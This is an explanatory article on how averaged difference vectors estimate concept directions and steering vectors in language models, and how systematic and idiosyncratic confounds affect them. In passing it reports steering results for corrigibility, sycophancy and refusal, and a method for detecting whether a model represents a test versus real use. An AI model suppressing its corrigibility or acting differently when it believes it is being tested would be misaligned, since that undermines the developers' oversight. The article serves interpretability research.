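# Systematic and idiosyncratic confounds in averaged difference vectors

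## Concept directions and the averaging of word pairs

An averaged difference vector is an estimate of how a language model represents a concept, such as the contrast between male and female. Researchers collect pairs of words or prompts that should differ only in that concept, subtract the model's vector for one member of each pair from its vector for the other, and average the differences. The result is a direction in the model's vector space, which they can use to detect the concept in a text or to push the model's output toward it. Real pairs also differ in unwanted ways, called confounds. For example, one word may be rarer or longer than its partner, or have a second meaning. Averaging shrinks the confounds that vary at random from pair to pair but keeps those that run in the same direction in most pairs, so even a large set of pairs can yield a direction that mixes the concept with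 something else.

### How a language model scores tokens

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary; LLaMA-2 7B, a model from Meta with seven billion parameters, has 32,000 of them. To choose the next token, the model first turns the whole text so far, the context x, into a single vector λ(x). It also stores one fixed vector for every token y in the vocabulary, the unembedding vector γ(y). In LLaMA-2 7B these vectors have 4,096 entries each. The score of a token is the dot product of the two vectors, and a function known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

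P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′))

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary and makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the context is "Long live the", and the dot product comes to 9 for *king* and 7 for *queen* (invented numbers). Then *king* is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as *queen*. The denominators cancel in that ratio, and its logarithm depends on the two tokens only through the difference between their vectors:

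log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

The choice between the two tokens therefore depends on their unembedding vectors only through the difference γ(queen) − γ(king). The individual vectors are less meaningful, because the softmax uses only the differences between them, and adding the same vector to all 32,000 would leave every probability unchanged.

### Counterfactual pairs, and why one is not enough

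*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) starts from this difference and defines a concept as any factor of variation that can change in isolation. For example, male to female and English to French are separate concepts because a text can change in one without changing in the other. Two words or prompts that should differ only in the concept form a counterfactual pair, and the standard example is *king* and *queen*. Subtracting one word's or prompt's vector from the other's gives the pair's difference vector. *Queen* minus *king* points from male to female, and swapping the order reverses the direction.

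In the ideal case, every difference vector for a concept is a positive multiple of a single direction w, the concept direction. *Queen* minus *king* would then be exactly parallel to *woman* minus *man*, and one pair would be enough to determine w.

The difference between the vectors for *king* and *queen* does not isolate gender. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, pointed out that Queen is also a musical group, so the word appears in many contexts where *king* does not. Subtracting the vector for *king* from the vector for *queen* therefore captures some association with rock music as well as femininity.

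*Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) measured the cosine similarity between difference vectors for the same relation in word2vec, an older system that learns one vector per word from the words that surround it. The word pairs came from the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which has forty relations with fifty pairs each. A cosine of 1 means two vectors are parallel, and 0 means they are at right angles. The mean was 0.295 for grammatical inflections such as singular and plural. It was 0.198, an angle of about 79 degrees, for the encyclopedic relations, which include male and female, and 0.031 for relations such as synonyms and antonyms. These figures suggest that a single difference vector mostly reflects its own two words, and that the shared relation is a fairly small part of it.

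Drozd and colleagues proposed the obvious remedy, averaging the differences over a relation's word pairs, and were surprised that they could find nobody who had tried it. They held out two pairs at a time, averaged the differences over the remaining pairs, and added that average to the vector for the first word of each held-out pair. They then checked whether the nearest word vector belonged to the correct second word. With GloVe, another set of word vectors, accuracy on encyclopedic relations rose from 31.5% with single pairs to 44.8% with the average, and on inflections from 59.9% to 68.8%. Averaging helped less on word-formation relations such as *bake* and *baker*, where accuracy rose only from 10.2% to 11.2%.

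Fournier and colleagues supply a formula that shows where the gain comes from. Scale each of N difference vectors to length one, and let s be the mean cosine between two of them. The mean cosine between a difference vector and the average of the whole set is then

√(1/N + s·(N − 1)/N)

With N = 50 and s = 0.198, this gives 0.46, so the average is much closer to a typical pair than another pair is. Some of that closeness arises only because each pair is included in the average. Fifty difference vectors with no common direction (s = 0) would still give 0.14.

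### Averaging the pairs

Park and colleagues carried the average over to the unembedding vectors of a modern language model. Their stated reason for taking a mean is a footnote that cites Drozd and colleagues and Fournier and colleagues and mentions the consistency of the resulting direction. Write d_i for the difference vector of pair i, for instance γ(queen) − γ(king). The averaged direction over n pairs is

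d̄ = (1/n) Σ_i d_i

and Park and colleagues then divide it by its length.

They did this in LLaMA-2 7B for 27 concepts. Most are grammatical or semantic relations, four are language pairs such as English and French, and one is the contrast between common and uncommon synonyms, which makes word frequency itself a concept. The word pairs came from BATS for 18 concepts, from ChatGPT-4 for eight, and from a list of world capitals for one.

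Only words that form a single token could be used. LLaMA-2's tokenizer splits *princess* into "prin" and "cess", so the model has no unembedding vector for *princess*, and its pair with *prince* was excluded. This restriction makes the sets much smaller. BATS lists fifty pairs per relation, but Park and colleagues used only eleven for male and female.

| Concept | Example pair | Pairs used |
|---|---|---|
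| pronoun ⇒ possessive | he, his | 4 |
| adjective ⇒ un + adjective | able, unable | 5 |
| male ⇒ female | actor, actress | 11 |
| country ⇒ capital | Austria, Vienna | 15 |
| frequent ⇒ infrequent | bad, terrible | 32 |
| English ⇒ French | April, avril | 46 |
| noun ⇒ plural | album, albums | 63 |

The median over all 27 concepts is 21 pairs, which is not many for estimating a direction in 4,096 dimensions. The words that pass the filter can also be fragments of unrelated words. For example, the French *est* ("east") is also a token in *estuary* and *estrogen*, so its vector has to represent those uses too. Park and colleagues could not remove this problem and say that it adds a lot of noise.

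Dividing by a length presupposes a way of measuring length, and here the softmax gives no guidance. One can stretch or skew the space of unembedding vectors with any invertible matrix, undo the change in the context vectors, and get exactly the same probabilities with different angles. Park and colleagues wanted a measure under which concepts that can vary freely of one another, such as male–female and English–French, come out perpendicular. They call it the causal inner product, and the version they use is

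⟨u, v⟩_C = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. The formula equals an ordinary dot product after rescaling the space so that these vectors spread equally in every direction.

The causal inner product matters for comparing one concept with another, but it doesn't change the direction of the average itself, since dividing d̄ by its causal length changes only its length. If the raw mean points away from w, so does the normalized one. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that later work weakened the evidence from perpendicular concepts, because even random concepts can be nearly perpendicular in a space with so many dimensions.

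This method is still in use. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied the same average and the same inner product to 28 language contrasts in three newer models, Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Their pairs are word translations, which they describe as a practical proxy for ideal counterfactual pairs, and the same description fits nearly every pair set in this literature.

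### From words to prompts

Many concepts, such as refusing a request or flattering the user, have no convenient word pairs. For these, researchers use activations, the vectors that a model computes inside its layers while it processes a text. Each pair now consists of two whole prompts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The researcher runs the model on both, records the activation at a chosen layer and position in each, and subtracts one activation from the other to get the difference vector.

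Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, took the difference between a model's activations on a single pair of prompts, "Love" and "Hate". They multiplied this difference by a chosen strength and added it to the model's activations while it continued the sentence "I hate you because". The model then wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" instead of the insult it produced without the addition. A direction added to activations to change a model's behavior is called a steering vector.

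Work on steering vectors also soon moved from one pair to many. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built their pairs from multiple-choice questions. The two prompts in a pair contain the same question and the same two options, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behavior and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. The steering vector is the mean of the activation differences at that letter, which is the formula for d̄ with activations in place of unembedding vectors. Panickssery and colleagues argue that using hundreds of diverse pairs reduces the noise in the vector. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) used 250 pairs for each of 36 behaviors and likewise holds that the average gives a cleaner estimate than a single pair can.

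The derivation from the softmax does not carry over from words to prompts, because it concerns the last step of the model, where context vectors are combined with unembedding vectors. Lee and colleagues stress that the theory of Park and colleagues covers only this last layer, while steering usually takes place in the middle ones. Panickssery and colleagues, for example, got their largest effects around layer 13 of 32 in the smaller of their two models. The case for averaging activations is therefore largely that it has worked well enough to stay popular. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) adopts the mean difference as the simpler and well-supported choice, and *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) takes it as the standard definition of a steering vector.

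### Reading a concept and changing behavior

To read a concept from a model, a researcher takes the dot product of an averaged direction with one of the model's vectors and looks at the sign and size of the result. Park and colleagues did this with context vectors from French and Spanish Wikipedia. As expected, their French–Spanish direction, built from 35 word pairs, separated the two languages, and the male–female direction did not. Panickssery and colleagues read activations token by token. Phrases such as "I cannot help" scored positive on their refusal vector, and a phrase about hacking into a friend's account scored negative. More recently, *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses a normalized mean difference to detect whether a model represents its situation as a test or as real use.

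To change a model's behavior, Park and colleagues multiply their averaged direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹, which converts a direction among output tokens into one among context vectors, and then add the result to λ(x) at increasing strength. For "Long live the", the most likely next token is *king* at strength 0 and *queen* at strength 0.2. By 0.4, *king* has left the top five. The same addition does not shift the odds between *King* and *king*, which differ only in capitalization. The target word does not always become the most likely. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the strongest addition puts *woman* first and *queen* second.

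Steering vectors from averaged activations have had similar but more varied results. Panickssery and colleagues measured the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the answer matching each behavior. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept changes from developers, adding the vector raised this probability from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.45. For sycophancy, adding the vector slightly lowered the probability, from 0.63 to 0.60, instead of raising it.

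Success of this kind shows that an averaged direction contains the concept, but it doesn't show what else the direction contains. The mean of the differences equals the difference of the means, so d̄ is the average vector of all the female words minus the average vector of all the male words. If the partners are swapped, so that *king* goes with *actress* and *actor* with *queen*, d̄ stays exactly the same. Careful pairing therefore helps only by determining which words are in the set. The average includes anything that separates the female words as a group from the male words as a group.

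Prompts allow tighter control than words, and Panickssery and colleagues argue that keeping the question fixed cancels "other confounding variables". This cancels whatever both prompts share, but the prompts still differ in the answer letter as well as the behavior, and the same researchers found that activations always separate by letter. If "A" marked the behavior more often than "B", part of the difference between the letters would remain in the average.

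As a researcher adds more pairs of the same sort, d̄ converges to the mean difference over all the pairs that the selection method could have produced. With perfect counterfactual pairs, this mean would lie along w. With pairs like *king* and *queen*, how far it departs from the direction of w depends on what other differences the pairs share.

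## The three parts of a difference vector

To see which unwanted differences survive averaging, write the difference vector of pair i as a sum of three terms:

d_i = w + b + e_i

The concept direction w is the part that comes from the concept. Its length here is the concept's average effect over the pairs. The vector b is the average of the unwanted differences over every pair that the selection method could have produced, so it is the same in every d_i. The random term e_i is whatever remains in pair i, and it averages to zero over those possible pairs. For *king* and *queen*, e_i contains most of *queen*'s association with rock music, which few other female words have. It also includes variation in the concept's strength, since Park and colleagues allow gender to move some word vectors further than others.

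Averaging over n pairs gives

d̄ = w + b + (1/n) Σ_i e_i

The last term shrinks as n grows, in proportion to 1/√n if the pairs are independent, but the other two terms do not shrink.

One can always split a vector this way, but the split is most useful if the effects of different properties are roughly additive. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) assumes this. If a model's vector for a text is a sum of contributions from its properties, then the difference between two vectors is the sum of the changes in those contributions. The paper's example compares "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame". The adjective, color and texture change, while the contributions of the shape and object cancel.

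### What cancels and what stays

Subtracting one activation in a pair from the other cancels any property the two share. *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) shows this with the prompts "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was" in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. The tokens whose unembedding vectors are closest to either prompt's activation are mostly function words such as "not" and "more". After subtraction, these disappear and the closest tokens include "fried", "crispy" and "delicious".

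Averaging across pairs cancels properties that differ at random from one pair to the next. Tuomi suggests comparing the hot dog with an angry dog, a small dog and a pet dog, and averaging the three differences. Anger, size and being a pet each matter in only one comparison, so averaging cuts each of them to about a third. Edibility matters in all three, so averaging does not reduce it.

A property that differs in the same direction in most pairs does not cancel in the average, even if it is unintended. The three comparisons share at least two differences. Tuomi names edibility as the only one, but angry, small and pet dogs are also alive, and a hot dog is not. Adding a brown dog and a sleepy dog would not reduce that second difference, because they are alive too.

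Unwanted differences can also be large. When Tuomi wrote "the" in lower case in the cold-dog prompt only, the highest-ranked food word at layer 20 fell from rank 3 to rank 12, and "sold" and "more" rose to the top. Changing the capitalization alone produced a difference vector of length 40, compared with about 68 for the food contrast. Averaging over many such pairs would cancel this difference if the capital letter fell on either side at random, but would keep all of it if the capital letter always fell on the same side.

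### The contribution of a measurable confound

Suppose a confound such as log word frequency has a linear effect: each extra unit adds the same vector c to a word's representation. If the gap in pair i is g_i, the confound adds g_i·c to that pair's difference vector. Its contribution to the average over n pairs is then

(1/n) Σ_i g_i·c = ḡ·c

where ḡ is the mean gap. In words, the contribution is the effect per unit times the mean gap. Over all the pairs that the selection method could produce, the same calculation gives the confound's share of b, and each pair's departure from the mean gap goes into e_i. With several confounds, b is the sum of their separate contributions.

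The size of individual gaps matters little, as two invented lists of four gaps show. The gaps are differences in natural log frequency, so +0.8 means the female word is 2.2 times as common as its male partner, and +0.3 means it is 1.35 times as common.

| List | Gaps in log frequency | Average size, ignoring sign | Mean gap | Contribution to d̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | +0.8, −0.7, +0.3, −0.4 | 0.55 | 0 | none |
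| Steady | +0.3, +0.2, +0.4, +0.3 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.3·c |

The scattered list has the worse mismatches, yet only the steady list contaminates the average. Inspecting pairs one at a time can therefore mislead. A researcher who threw out the worst pair in the scattered list, the one with a gap of +0.8, would be left with a mean gap of −0.27 and would have introduced a confound that was not there before. (The scattered list sums to exactly zero by design. Four gaps drawn at random would usually leave a small remainder.)

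Consistency is a matter of degree. Of the gaps +0.8, −0.2, +0.9 and −0.3, two are positive and two are negative, but their mean is also 0.3, so they add the same 0.3·c as the steady list. If a confound with only two values runs one way in a share p of the pairs and the other way in the rest, the average keeps a fraction 2p − 1 of its full effect. For example, if "A" marked the behavior in 60% of the multiple-choice pairs of Panickssery and colleagues, the average would keep 20% of the difference between the letters, and at 75% it would keep half.

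*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) says that topic, writing style and length can enter a difference of means this way when the dataset is not balanced on them. It adds that hidden imbalances can remain even after explicit balancing.

One reason is that the mean-gap formula holds only when the confound's effect is linear. Suppose the effect of frequency grows with the square of log frequency. If log frequency goes from 1 to 3 in one pair and from 6 to 4 in another, the gaps are +2 and −2 and average to zero, but the squares change by +8 and −20, which average to −6. A zero mean gap removes a confound only if the researcher measures the confound on a scale where its effect is roughly linear.

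### Why new partners do not change the average

Call the vectors of the female words u_i and those of the male words v_i. Rearranging the sum gives

d̄ = (1/n) Σ_i (u_i − v_i) = (1/n) Σ_i u_i − (1/n) Σ_i v_i = ū − v̄

Here ū and v̄ are the means of the two groups. Re-pairing the vectors changes only the order of the v_i in their sum.

The same proof applies to the gaps. Suppose two female words have log frequencies of 5.3 and 4.2, and two male words have 5.0 and 4.0. Pairing them in that order gives gaps of +0.3 and +0.2, and swapping the partners gives +1.3 and −0.8. The mean gap is 0.25 both times, even though the swapped gaps look like harmless scatter, and the researcher can change it only by changing the words.

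Some researchers skip the pairing. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) defines a steering vector as the mean activation over prompts that show a concept minus the mean over prompts that do not, and the two groups can differ in size. When the groups are the same size, this equals d̄. Pairing still guides the choice of words. Someone looking for the female counterpart of *actor* will add *actress* rather than *nurse*, which keeps the occupation the same in both groups.

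The equality holds only for the plain mean. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, scale each difference vector to a fixed length before adding them, so the choice of partners affects their result. In their derivation, they treat the scaled differences as random scatter around a mean direction and take that direction to be the concept, which amounts to assuming no systematic confound.

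A theorem in favor of the plain mean has a similar limit. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that no single vector brings the activations of the negative examples closer, in mean squared distance, to those of their positive partners than the mean difference does. If every positive activation equals its negative partner plus a fixed vector v*, the mean recovers v* exactly. But v* is then w + b. The mean best summarizes how the two groups in the dataset differ, including any differences the researcher did not intend.

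### What the pairs cannot separate

Nguyen and Leng point out that *king* and *queen* also fit the concepts "from k-words to q-words" and "from one playing card to the next lower one". Adding the pair *actor* and *actress* rules out both readings, but more pairs cannot rule out a reading that fits all of them.

The algebra behind this is short. For any vector a,

w + b = (w + a) + (b − a)

so a concept direction w with a confound b produces exactly the same difference vectors as a concept direction w + a with a confound b − a. Suppose, in a two-dimensional toy model, that gender points along the first axis with length 1 and frequency adds 0.3 along the second. The average is then (1, 0.3), about 17 degrees away from gender. The same data would arise if gender itself pointed along (1, 0.3) and there were no confound. Difference vectors from a single source therefore identify only the sum w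 + b.

Separating the two requires information beyond the difference vectors, such as measured gaps for a regression or a second set of pairs in which the confound behaves differently. Joshi and colleagues' method can recover individual concepts from pairs in which several change at once, but nothing in the data distinguishes two concepts that always change together. Their theory therefore requires that, for each concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged include changes in every other concept under study.

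This seems to conflict with Park and colleagues' claim that their unembedding representation would not include correlated concepts. They compare it with a probe, a classifier that learns to predict a concept from a model's vectors. If French text were disproportionately about men, a probe could learn to treat maleness as a sign of French.

The claim holds for ideal pairs but does not carry over to an average of imperfect ones. *King* and *roi* both refer to men, so subtraction removes gender however many men appear in French text. But many English nouns for people are gender-neutral, and dictionaries usually translate them with the masculine French form, such as *ami* for *friend* and *voisin* for *neighbor*. A list with enough of these pairs would add some maleness to the English–French direction. Word rarity could enter in the same way, because 90% of LLaMA-2's training text is English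 and the French word in a pair will tend to be rarer.

Close agreement among the difference vectors would not show that they follow the concept direction w alone. If all the pairs had the same unwanted gap b and no random term, every difference vector would lie along w + b, which would look just like a perfect concept direction. The separate requirement that counterfactual pairs differ only in the concept excludes b. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, rely on the same requirement when they derive concept directions from a theory of next-token prediction. They note that constructing such sentences is hard even for human annotators, and in their own experiments they use the pairs of Park and colleagues.

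In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) measured a case where the unwanted part is much larger than the wanted one. They built one steering vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Each pair of prompts presented the same moral dilemma, once with an instruction to apply the framework and once with a neutral instruction to decide and give reasons. The two prompts therefore differ both in whether the instruction asks for an ethical framework and in which framework it asks for.

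Xu and Sun write the Kantian vector as s + d and the utilitarian vector as s − d. The shared part s plays the role of b for anyone who wants Kantian reasoning in particular. In three models with seven to nine billion parameters, d made up 5–8% of each vector's squared length, so s was roughly four times as long as d. The shared part pointed in nearly the same direction as the vector for a general request to apply an ethical framework.

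Asking for a framework in the prompt raised that framework's score in the model's answers and lowered the other's, but the two steering vectors had matching effects on both scores. At the weaker of two steering strengths, between a fifth and more than half of the answers were word for word the same under both vectors. More dilemmas would not have helped, because every pair contains the same contrast between instructions. Only the comparison with a second vector showed how much of the first was generic. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, built in the same way, had much less in common, and each moved the answers toward its own tone.

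### When the concept itself changes sign

So far, the concept has differed in the same direction in every pair. In Contrast-Consistent Search, an early method for finding what a model represents as true, the concept changes sign between pairs while an unwanted difference stays constant. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) developed the method in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* so that it would not need any correct answers. They took yes–no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and completed each one once with "Yes" and once with "No".

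Subtract the activation for "No" from the activation for "Yes". The wording differs in the same way for every question, but the difference in truth depends on the correct answer:

d_i = a + s_i·t + e_i

Here a is the effect of ending in "Yes" rather than "No", t is the effect of being true rather than false, and s_i is +1 if the correct answer is yes and −1 if it is no. If a share p of the questions have the answer yes, the average over many questions approaches a + (2p − 1)·t. Burns and colleagues balanced their answers, so p is one half, the truth term disappears, and a plain average would keep only the wording effect a.

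They therefore subtracted the mean of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No". This removes d̄ from every difference vector and leaves +t or −t plus the random term. The differences now vary along the truth direction, so Burns and colleagues could look for it by finding the direction of greatest variation. Across five models and ten datasets, this method classified answers with 70.1% average accuracy. Their main method, which trains a classifier to give a statement and its negation probabilities that sum to one, reached 71.2%, and the models' own calibrated answers reached 67.2%. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) suggests that much of the accuracy comes from the contrast pairs and that the training objective may matter little.

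Follow-up work also found an exception to the rule that shared properties cancel. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B about the sentiment of film reviews. They ended both prompts in each pair with the same irrelevant word, for example "banana" in half of the pairs and "shed" in the other half. Subtraction should have removed the shared word, but Contrast-Consistent Search was right only 53% of the time, close to guessing, while a classifier trained on the correct labels reached 94%.

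Laurito and colleagues' explanation is that a model can represent a combination of properties with its own direction. "Positive" followed by "banana" then has an effect beyond those of the two words separately, and the "negative" prompt lacks this extra effect. In their formula, the average difference contains the wording term plus half of the extra term for each irrelevant word. When they grouped similar pairs automatically and subtracted the means within each group, accuracy rose to 77%. A shared property is sure to cancel only to the extent that its effect simply adds to the effects of other properties.

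### When a consistent gap is part of the concept

Calling something a confound requires deciding what belongs to the concept. *Actress* is longer than *actor*, and *hostess* is longer than *host*, but few people would call length a part of being female. Park and colleagues' notion of causal separability can turn this intuition into a test. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed, so that every combination of values exists. Gender and language are causally separable, as *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine* show. English to French and English to Russian are not, because one word cannot make both changes at once.

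By this test, a consistent gap is a confound if the property and the concept can vary independently. Length and gender can vary independently, since *aunt* is shorter than *uncle* and *niece* is shorter than *nephew*. If the female words in a list are always longer, that reflects the choice of words, and a different list could avoid it. If no such list is possible even in principle, the property is part of the concept, and removing it would change what the direction stands for. Whether a property is a confound also depends on the concept being studied. Frequency is a confound when comparing male and female words, but not when comparing common and uncommon synonyms.

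The test has limits, because two properties can occur in every combination and still not have separate effects. *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of sex and species in a model that generates images. Both deer and humans can be male or female, but male deer have antlers and men do not, so no part of the image shows sex independently of species. The paper therefore uses a stricter definition, which requires each concept to control its own part of the output. Its method for editing one concept at a time failed on this example. In such a case, no single w for sex would be correct for both species.

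Independence can also hold in only one direction. An answer can apply an ethical framework without being Kantian, but a Kantian answer must apply one. Whether the shared part that Xu and Sun found counts as a confound therefore depends on which alternative the researcher has in mind. It is a necessary part of Kantian reasoning if the alternative is a neutral answer, but it is irrelevant if the alternative is a utilitarian answer, because both answers have it.

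Finally, the concept may itself cause the gap. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) discusses a classifier that judges the sentiment of news articles, some of which mention Donald Trump. His presence in an article influences which adjectives the writer chooses. Adjectives vary whether or not he is mentioned, so they can be separated from his name, but a researcher might reasonably include them in the effect of mentioning him. Feder and colleagues decide which concepts to hold fixed by drawing a diagram of what causes what, and they acknowledge that this diagram comes from the researcher's model of the world, not from the text.

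## How averaging shrinks idiosyncratic confounds

Suppose for now that the pairs have no systematic confound, so that b = 0 and d_i = w + e_i. The error of the averaged direction is then the mean of the random terms:

d̄ − w = (1/n) Σ_i e_i

Averaging over n pairs divides each pair's quirk, such as *queen*'s association with rock music, by n. But all n pairs contribute quirks, so the total error depends on how those quirks combine.

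### The V/n law

The squared length of the error is a sum over every combination of two pairs:

‖d̄ − w‖² = (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j e_i·e_j

In n of these terms, i and j are the same pair, and the product is the squared length of that pair's random term. Its expected value is the total variance V. In all the other terms, i and j are different pairs. If the pairs are independent, their quirks agree in some combinations and conflict in others, and the expected product is zero. Only n·V remains of the double sum, and dividing by n² gives

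E‖d̄ − w‖² = V/n

Averaging ten times as many pairs cuts the squared error to a tenth and the length of the error vector to about a third. This holds even if the noise is not normally distributed or is larger in some dimensions than in others.

The angle follows from a right triangle. Let w have length 1. The random error lies mostly at right angles to w, because w is only one of thousands of directions. The averaged direction is therefore roughly the hypotenuse of a triangle whose other sides are w, with length 1, and the error, with length √(V/n). Its cosine with w is

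cos(d̄, w) ≈ 1/√(1 + V/n)

Take V = 25, which makes a typical random term five times as long as the concept direction.

| Pairs n | Squared error V/n | Cosine with w | Angle from w | Length of d̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0.20 | 79° | 5.1 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.53 | 58° | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 27° | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.99 | 9° | 1.0 |

Reaching a target cosine c takes about V·c²/(1 − c²) pairs. Here that is roughly 230 pairs for a cosine of 0.95 and 1,230 for 0.99. The number depends only on the ratio of V to the squared length of w, so a concept with half the effect on the vectors needs four times as many pairs.

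The triangle overstates the error in the average's direction when much of V lies along w, as it would if the pairs differed mainly in how strongly they express the concept. Such variation changes the average's length more than its direction.

The last column of the table explains a result in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. Bas and Novak (2025) built steering vectors for 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B. As the number of examples grew, the raw difference between positive and negative activations became smaller, while steering improved. A vector averaged over few examples is longer because it still contains random error. Length is therefore a poor guide to quality. Across the 50 behaviors, the size of the difference had almost no correlation with steering success (r = −0.045).

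### Why a single pair is so noisy

V is the total variance across all 4,096 dimensions of a LLaMA-2 7B vector. Suppose V = 25 and the noise is equally strong in every direction. The variance in each direction is then 25/4,096, or about 0.006, and the standard deviation is about 0.08. Along w, where the correct value is 1, a single pair would typically be off by only 0.08. The correct value is zero in the other 4,095 directions, but the small errors there combine into a vector of length 5. The difference vector therefore ends up 79 degrees from the concept direction, even though its error in each direction is small. With the same noise per direction in a three-dimensional space, V would be 0.018 and one pair would have a cosine of 0.99 with w.

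One can estimate V from the agreement between pairs. Two independent difference vectors share only w, so their expected cosine is about 1/(1 + V), with V measured in units of w's squared length. The mean cosines that Fournier and colleagues found in word2vec imply that V is about 2.4 for inflections, 4 for encyclopedic relations such as male and female, and 31 for relations such as synonyms and antonyms. If the figure of 4 also held in LLaMA-2, the average of the eleven male–female pairs used by Park and colleagues would have a cosine of about 0.86 with w. This is a rough guess, because LLaMA-2 is very different from word2vec.

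Such estimates, like all measurements of convergence, concern the direction the average approaches as n grows. If the pairs have a systematic confound, that direction is w + b.

### How fast real directions settle

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) tested the 1/n pattern most directly in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. A concept activation vector is a direction that separates examples of a concept, such as striped textures, from random examples in a model's training data. They proved that when the concept examples stay fixed, the vector's total variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. When the vector is a plain difference of means, its total variance is exactly that of one random example divided by N. They confirmed the pattern on images, tables, text and combinations of data types. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, they computed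 the vectors ten times with new random examples and summed the variance over all features. A curve of the form a/N + b described the decline.

When a researcher samples n concept examples and N random examples, the expected squared error is V₊/n + V₋/N, where V₊ and V₋ are the total variances of a single concept example and a single random example. Wenkmann and Garreau's variance covers only the second term, because every run uses the same concept examples. In Broden, a widely used image collection, a concept has about 50 examples on average. With millions of random images, the vector would be almost identical from run to run, but it would still contain the quirks of those 50 or so concept examples.

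They also proved that results can vary between runs even when the vector is stable. One common measure is the share of images in a class for which moving along the vector raises the class score. If the class score barely responds to the concept for some images, those images may be counted in some runs and not in others, even when N is very large.

Braun measured how steering vectors converge with more pairs, using 36 behavior datasets in Llama 2 7B Chat. For each behavior, he computed a reference vector from 500 pairs and compared it with the averages of random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, drawing 25 subsets of each size. For most datasets, the cosine similarity passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. Braun concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for most behaviors.

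The subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, which inflates these figures. A subset of 100 makes up a fifth of the reference, so the two averages share some of their random error as well as their common direction. Even if the pairs had no common direction at all, the expected cosine would be about √(100/500) = 0.45. In general, for a subset of n pairs from a reference of N, the cosine is about

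√((1 + V/N) / (1 + V/n))

A cosine of 0.9 at 100 pairs then corresponds to V ≈ 31, and the subset's corrected cosine, measured against the true limit of the average, is 0.87. A cosine of 0.95 at 150 pairs corresponds to V ≈ 24 and a corrected cosine of 0.93. The correction is small, and Braun's default of 250 pairs would still give about 0.95 or better for most of the datasets.

The averaged vectors converged faster for behaviors that were easier to steer. This may be because the pairs for those behaviors share a stronger common direction, which makes V smaller relative to that direction's squared length. By the formula, fewer pairs are then enough.

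### A test without overlap

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) avoided the overlap by comparing vectors from separate sets of texts. They had two language models write matched short stories for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception, with 1,000 stories for each pole. The two stories in a match start from the same premise, but one expresses the concept and the other its opposite. The researchers averaged the activations over each story and took the difference between the two poles' means.

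They then split the stories into two halves of 500 per pole and computed a vector from each half. The median cosine between the two vectors was 0.994 to 0.995, depending on the model. For vectors computed from quarters of 250 per pole, it was 0.988 to 0.990. The expected cosine between two independent averages of n pairs is about 1/(1 + V/n), which falls short of 1 by roughly V/n. Doubling n should therefore halve the shortfall, and it did, from about 0.011 to about 0.0055.

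In a separate experiment, they drew the stories for the two poles independently instead of keeping the matches together. Solving the same formula for V makes the two experiments comparable:

| Stories per pole | How they drew them | Cosine between two vectors | Implied V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | poles separately | 0.39–0.47 | 9–13 |
| 128 | poles separately | 0.91–0.93 | 10–13 |
| 250 | matched stories together | 0.988–0.990 | 2.5–3.0 |
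| 500 | matched stories together | 0.994–0.995 | 2.5–3.0 |

Within each experiment, the implied V hardly changes with the number of stories, as the V/n law predicts. Between the experiments it differs by a factor of about four, which shows what matching is good for. If u is the vector of one story and v the vector of its partner, the variance of their difference is

V = V_u + V_v − 2C

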